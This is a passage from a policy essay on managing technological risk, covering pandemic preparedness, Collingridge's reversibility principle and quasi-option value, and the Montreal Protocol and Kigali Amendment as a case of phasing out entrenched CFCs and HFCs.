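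New Zealand is a remote island country that closed its borders early, so the comparison exaggerates how badly the index failed. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, but it found fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another. A later study by Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for the age of each population and for unreported deaths, and found that countries with higher scores suffered less, with the United States a clear exception. The scores probably measured useful things, such as laboratories and emergency plans, but could not show whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate.

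Support for preparedness has since weakened in the United States. Staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which helped design Moderna's vaccine, were ordered to remove language about biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

### When defences backfire

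Work on defence can also help attackers. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax that killed five Americans. The FBI concluded the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. He died before he could be tried, and a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence alone did not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skills and materials from a programme meant to protect people from anthrax.

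It can be hard to tell in advance whether a technology will help or harm. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks forecasts are more reliable when a danger follows from a technology's defining features, as with a toxin that lasts for centuries, or when the technology improves gradually. General-purpose technologies such as AI are much harder to judge.

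The same reasoning can support opposite policies. Many AI researchers want safety methods to advance before AI becomes more powerful. But some have argued for developing safe, very capable AI quickly because it could protect humanity from other dangerous technologies. Anyone who accepts the general principle still has to estimate how likely each danger is.

Rivals may also see a defence as a threat. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because each expected the other to respond to a strong defence by building more missiles. Competition also makes companies reluctant to move engineers from improving a product to making it safer, unless customers value safety or the law requires it.

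*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the 2022 preprint, concludes that people can "sometimes" identify a technology's effects and change its timing. That seems about right. The approach looks strongest for defences with a direct and easily tested effect, such as vaccines and air filters, and weakest where countries are racing each other or disagree about what counts as an attack.

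### General measures and measures against a single threat

General capacity may help only a little against each threat, so it can reduce overall risk less than a measure aimed at one. Suppose several threats each have a 10 percent chance of arising, and society fails to handle 20 percent of those that do. A vaccine would cut the failure rate for one of them from 20 to 10 percent. For the same money, better emergency planning would cut the rate for all of them from 20 to 18 percent. The planning would prevent more failures on average only if there were more than five threats.

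| Number of threats | Failures prevented by the vaccine | Failures prevented by planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |

The vaccine is better when there are fewer than five threats and planning is better when there are more. This assumes the government has correctly identified the threat the vaccine is for. The official inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 reported in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its plans dealt mainly with influenza and paid little attention to preventing the spread of a new disease.

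Some threats are common and well understood enough to justify their own defences. A city on a fault line should enforce strict building codes whatever else it does, and a children's hospital needs measles vaccine more than it needs a general plan. General capacity matters more when nobody can predict the next threat. Research on mRNA falls between a specific defence and general capacity, because it can help against many viruses but not against other kinds of threat, such as power cuts.

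Capacity that people use in ordinary years is probably the easiest to keep. The Seattle researchers could test for a new virus quickly because they already tested for flu every week, and a factory that makes mRNA cancer treatments would keep its staff in practice and its equipment running between pandemics. Governments would still have to pay for whatever has no everyday use, such as vaccines against a bird flu that may never spread among people.

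## Keeping choices reversible and leaving an entrenched technology

Vaccine research and emergency reserves prepare a society for threats it cannot predict. A society can also prepare to be wrong about technologies by choosing ones it can later change or give up. David Collingridge thought this was the best answer to the dilemma named after him, in which people discover a technology's harms only after it has become expensive to control. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised people to assume that some of their decisions would be mistaken and to prefer those whose errors they could find quickly and correct cheaply.

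### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that science advances by exposing mistakes. In Collingridge's view, a good decision has some or all of four properties. It is corrigible if its errors show up soon and are easy to fix. It is controllable if people can still change the resulting system after building it. It is flexible if it leaves other options open. It is insensitive to error if the result is tolerable even when the assumptions behind it were wrong.

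In the earlier example, large power stations take ten years to build and a design fault takes two more to appear, so twelve years' orders may share the fault. If a utility ordered smaller units that take two years to build, only four years' orders would have it. At $500 million to repair each year's orders, the fault would cost $6 billion with large stations and $2 billion with small ones. If the fault has a one in four chance of occurring, the smaller units are worth up to $1 billion extra over those twelve years. Large stations often produce cheaper electricity, so the utility might reasonably decide that this flexibility costs too much.

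Some useful projects cannot be flexible. A tunnel under the sea, for example, is useless until it is finished. The advice to keep choices reversible also depends on someone looking for errors. An agency that has promoted a technology for years has little wish to find evidence against it, so someone else should probably do the monitoring.

### The value of being able to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why an irreversible choice needs a higher standard than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Developers who leave it alone this year can still build on it next year, but they cannot restore it once they have built. Leaving it alone therefore has an additional value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, because people can still learn more and act on what they learn.

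Suppose adopting a technology now yields 10 units of benefit. There is a 70 percent chance that it later proves good, which adds 50 units, and a 30 percent chance that it proves harmful, which subtracts 100. A society can commit to it now, wait until the outcome is known, or adopt a version that yields 5 fewer units but can be abandoned without further loss.

| Choice | Result now | If good (70%) | If harmful (30%) | Average total |
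|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 10 | 50 | −100 | 15 |
| Wait, then adopt only if it is good | 0 | 50 | 0 | 35 |
| Adopt the reversible version | 5 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

A society that waits but learns nothing would still adopt the technology later, because the average result is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100, or 5 units. If it learns, waiting is worth 35 units. The quasi-option value of not committing is the difference, 30 units. Waiting beats irreversible adoption by only 20 units, because a society that waits gives up the immediate benefit of 10.

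Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will approve irreversible projects too often. In this example they would see an immediate gain of 10 and an average later gain of 5, and go ahead.

The reversible version yields 45 units on average before its extra cost. It is better than waiting if that cost is below 10 units, and better than irreversible adoption if it is below 30.

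### When waiting loses

Waiting is a mistake if the loss from delay exceeds the value of the knowledge gained. In the example, irreversible adoption becomes better than waiting once the immediate benefit exceeds 30 units.

A vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children, shows how much harm delay can do. American regulators licensed RotaShield in August 1998. Monitoring soon found that it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly 1 infant in 10,000, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. This was the quick, easy correction of an error that Collingridge advised. The makers of two replacement vaccines then each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants, and the first replacement reached American children in 2006. In the meantime, rotavirus was killing more than 400,000 children a year, mostly in poor countries, or about 1 in every 300 born worldwide.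 The withdrawal made sense in the United States, where few children died of the disease, but in much of Africa and Asia the flawed vaccine would probably have saved many more children than it harmed.

Waiting also fails if nobody learns anything in the meantime. It is then worth only 5 units in the example, against 15 for adopting at once. If there is a probability *s* that waiting reveals the answer, its value is

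5 + 30*s*

This exceeds 15 only when *s* is above one third. Many effects appear only when large numbers of people use a technology, so a society that merely postpones it may know no more in ten years than it does today. It can learn more from a limited trial, provided it can still stop.

Not adopting a technology can also be irreversible, although the example treats it as the safe choice. A country that delays building wind farms until it knows more about climate change avoids wasting money on turbines, but the carbon dioxide from its coal plants stays in the air for centuries.

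### Ways to keep an exit open

Engineers can divide a system into modules that connect in a fixed way, so that people can replace one part and keep the rest. For example, a port can buy new cranes without shipping lines having to buy new ships, because both handle the same standard steel container. But the connection itself becomes very hard to change. The standard container is slightly too narrow to load efficiently with European pallets, but widening it would mean altering ships, cranes, lorries and railway wagons all over the world.

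Open interfaces, which let any company's products connect, make it easier to change supplier. Since 2003 American mobile phone customers have been able to keep their number when they move to another company, so they no longer have to give everyone a new number. The companies had to pay for a shared system to redirect calls. Thieves then learned to use the system to transfer a victim's number to their own phone, where they received the security codes for the victim's bank account.

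Buying from several suppliers costs extra money that looks wasted until one of them fails. In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, under contracts worth up to $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion respectively. When Boeing's capsule developed thruster problems in 2024, its two astronauts stayed on the station and came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Two suppliers offer less protection if both depend on the same factory for a crucial part.

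A staged rollout gives a product to a small group first, as CrowdStrike now does with its updates. This catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a product seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 people has about a 10 percent chance of including anyone it harms. With 30,000 people, the chance is 95 percent. But a larger first stage also exposes more people, and everyone outside it has to wait for the product.

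A law can have an expiry date, so that it ends unless legislators renew it. But renewal can become a habit. In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was due to lapse after six months. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for more than 25 years and then replaced it with a permanent law. Expiry dates can also end rules that people still need, as when New START expired with no replacement.

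Finally, a government can make owners set aside money to remove what they build, but this works only if they set aside enough. Oil and gas companies that drill on American federal land must post bonds to cover cleanup. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office reported that these bonds averaged $2,122 per well, while cleaning up a well could cost between $20,000 and $145,000. The government has since raised the minimum bond. Larger bonds tie up money that a small company could otherwise invest, and some companies may not be able to afford them.

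### When users come to depend on the system

A society may have the legal and technical right to abandon a technology and still be unable to. The reversible version in the example was worth 40 units because the society could leave it without loss. If leaving means losing *k* units, the society loses them in the 30 percent of cases where the technology proves harmful, so the version is worth 40 − 0.3*k*.

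| Cost of leaving | Value of the reversible version | Compared with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Better than waiting (35) |
| 17 | 35 | About equal to waiting |
| 50 | 25 | Worse than waiting |
| 100 or more | 10 | Worse than irreversible adoption (15) |

If leaving costs more than 100 units, people are better off tolerating the harm, and the 5 units they paid for the option to leave are wasted.

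A technology usually becomes harder to leave as people build other things around it. Microsoft announced years in advance that it would stop issuing security updates for its Windows XP operating system in April 2014. About a quarter of the world's desktop computers still ran XP that month, as did hospital scanners and factory machines designed to last much longer than an operating system. The British government paid £5.5 million for another year of updates. In May 2017, as the WannaCry worm spread through hospitals and businesses, Microsoft issued a free fix for XP even though support had officially ended.

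A way out of an entrenched technology is more likely to work if people use it from time to time. A hospital could run on paper records for one day each year, and a government could keep buying from its second supplier even when the first is cheaper. Leaving is then easier because the hospital's staff are in practice and the second supplier is still in business. The authority to leave should also belong to someone who does not profit from staying.

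### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer, were already entrenched when the first warning came. Companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic circuits. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so it can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

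The United States and a few other countries banned CFCs from most spray cans in the late 1970s, when manufacturers could switch cheaply to other propellants or pumps. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

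The original Montreal Protocol was too weak to save the ozone layer, because it required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs by about 1998. But its negotiators had made it easy to strengthen. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, without each country having to ratify the change. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty fits Collingridge's advice well, since governments discovered within a year or so that their first target was inadequate and corrected it within a few more years.

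Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling CFCs to them and importing their refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. Each new member reduced the market open to non-members, so membership had increasing returns, like a technical standard. The treaty is now one of the few that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's summary *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

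Poorer countries also wanted help with the cost, and China and India joined the treaty only after governments agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays for the switch in developing countries. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, 28 percent less. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says that $335 million of this was carried over from earlier years, so the fund's difficulty is partly that it has not spent all the money it has. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion, but recommended an amount close to the previous record.

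### Substitutes that warmed the climate

Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. Both are strong greenhouse gases. The switch still helped the climate at first, because CFCs are even stronger. Over a century, a tonne of the HFC used in most car air conditioners causes about an eighth as much warming as a tonne of the CFC it replaced. But air conditioning was spreading. By 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, fast enough to double every five to seven years.

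On 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the treaty. The Kigali Amendment requires richer countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries must cut theirs by 80 percent by 2045, and a smaller group that includes India and the Gulf states must cut theirs by 85 percent by 2047. Of the treaty's 198 members, 175 have ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, but one year's fall is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

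The Ozone Secretariat expected that, without the amendment, HFC emissions would rise from 1.45 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 gigatonnes in 2050. The cuts should prevent more than 80 gigatonnes of emissions by 2050, about an eighth of what Tong and colleagues expected existing fossil-fuel equipment to emit. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment estimated that they would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

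Replacing the first dependency created a second one, on HFCs. Governments could deal with it because the treaty already had expert panels, a fund and officials who knew the industry. HFCs were also a familiar kind of product, and substitutes existed for many of their uses. Old equipment remains a problem, since an air conditioner can leak refrigerant for years after better models become available.

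### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, and the amount of them in the air is falling. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the summary of the UN assessment on the website of the American atmospheric agency, found that chlorine and bromine from long-lived substances were still declining. If current policies continue, that assessment expects ozone to return to its 1980 level at these dates, as WMO reports them:

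| Region | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
| Most of the world | about 2040 |
| Arctic | about 2045 |
| Antarctic | about 2066 |

The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer in 2066 would come 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning and 70 years after richer countries stopped using most CFCs. Some CFCs last about a century in the atmosphere, so the harm continues long after people stop using them. The earlier formula for the harm from a mistake counts only the years until people correct it, so it needs an extra term for harm that continues afterward.

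Weather can hide the ozone layer's recovery in any single year. The 2026 hole followed an unusually small one in 2025, but it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and covered an average of about 25 million square kilometres at its height. According to the Ozone Secretariat, scientists attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes an estimate by Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, that the hole could have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

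The treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, and this exemption now threatens to delay recovery. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of the feedstock would escape. The study found that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together these figures imply emissions about 19 times what negotiators would have expected from the amount used in 2000.

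If feedstock emissions continue at current rates, Reimann and colleagues expect them to delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come in about 2066. This is much later than the UN assessment's date of 2040 for most of the world, so the study presumably measures recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more informative than the date.

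Air measurements have exposed other problems. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, which countries were supposed to have stopped making in 2010, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly. Instruments also detect more HFC-23 than countries report. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical factories. At their November 2026 meeting, governments asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

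### Why fossil fuels are harder to leave

The ozone treaty succeeded under favourable conditions, many of which do not hold for fossil fuels:

| Condition | CFCs in the late 1980s | Fossil fuels now |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies, some of which could sell the substitutes | Thousands of companies and many governments, whose coal, oil and gas have few other uses |
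| Amount used | About 1 million tonnes a year | About 15 billion tonnes a year |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within about ten years | Good for electricity and cars, but often expensive for steel, cement and long flights |
| Visible harm | A hole that satellites could map, and a link to skin cancer | Many kinds of damage, most of which also have other causes |

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had fought regulation for years, but it accepted the need for international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements. A coal company has no comparable way to profit from solar power, because its mines and its workers' skills are of little use in making solar panels.

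The United States also stood to gain from acting alone. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2165 even if no other country took part, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. An estimate over such a long period is very uncertain, but the benefits would have exceeded the cost even if they had been fifty times smaller. By contrast, a country that stops burning coal pays most of the cost itself and shares the climate benefit with everyone else, although its own people get cleaner air.

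The treaty was partly responsible for one of these conditions, the availability of substitutes. In 1987, companies had no substitutes ready for many uses, and they searched much harder once they knew that CFCs would be phased out. Electronics manufacturers had considered CFCs essential for cleaning circuits, but they learned to use water or to avoid the need for cleaning. Germany's support for solar power similarly helped create the cheap panels that other countries now buy. A government that waits for good substitutes before setting a deadline may therefore wait longer than necessary.

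Governments can also copy the treaty's trade measures. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, based on the carbon dioxide their production releases. Exporters can reduce the charge by cutting their emissions or by showing they have already paid a carbon price at home, which gives their governments a reason to introduce one. But the charge applies only to goods a country sells to the European Union, and most of the world's coal burns in power stations that serve domestic customers.
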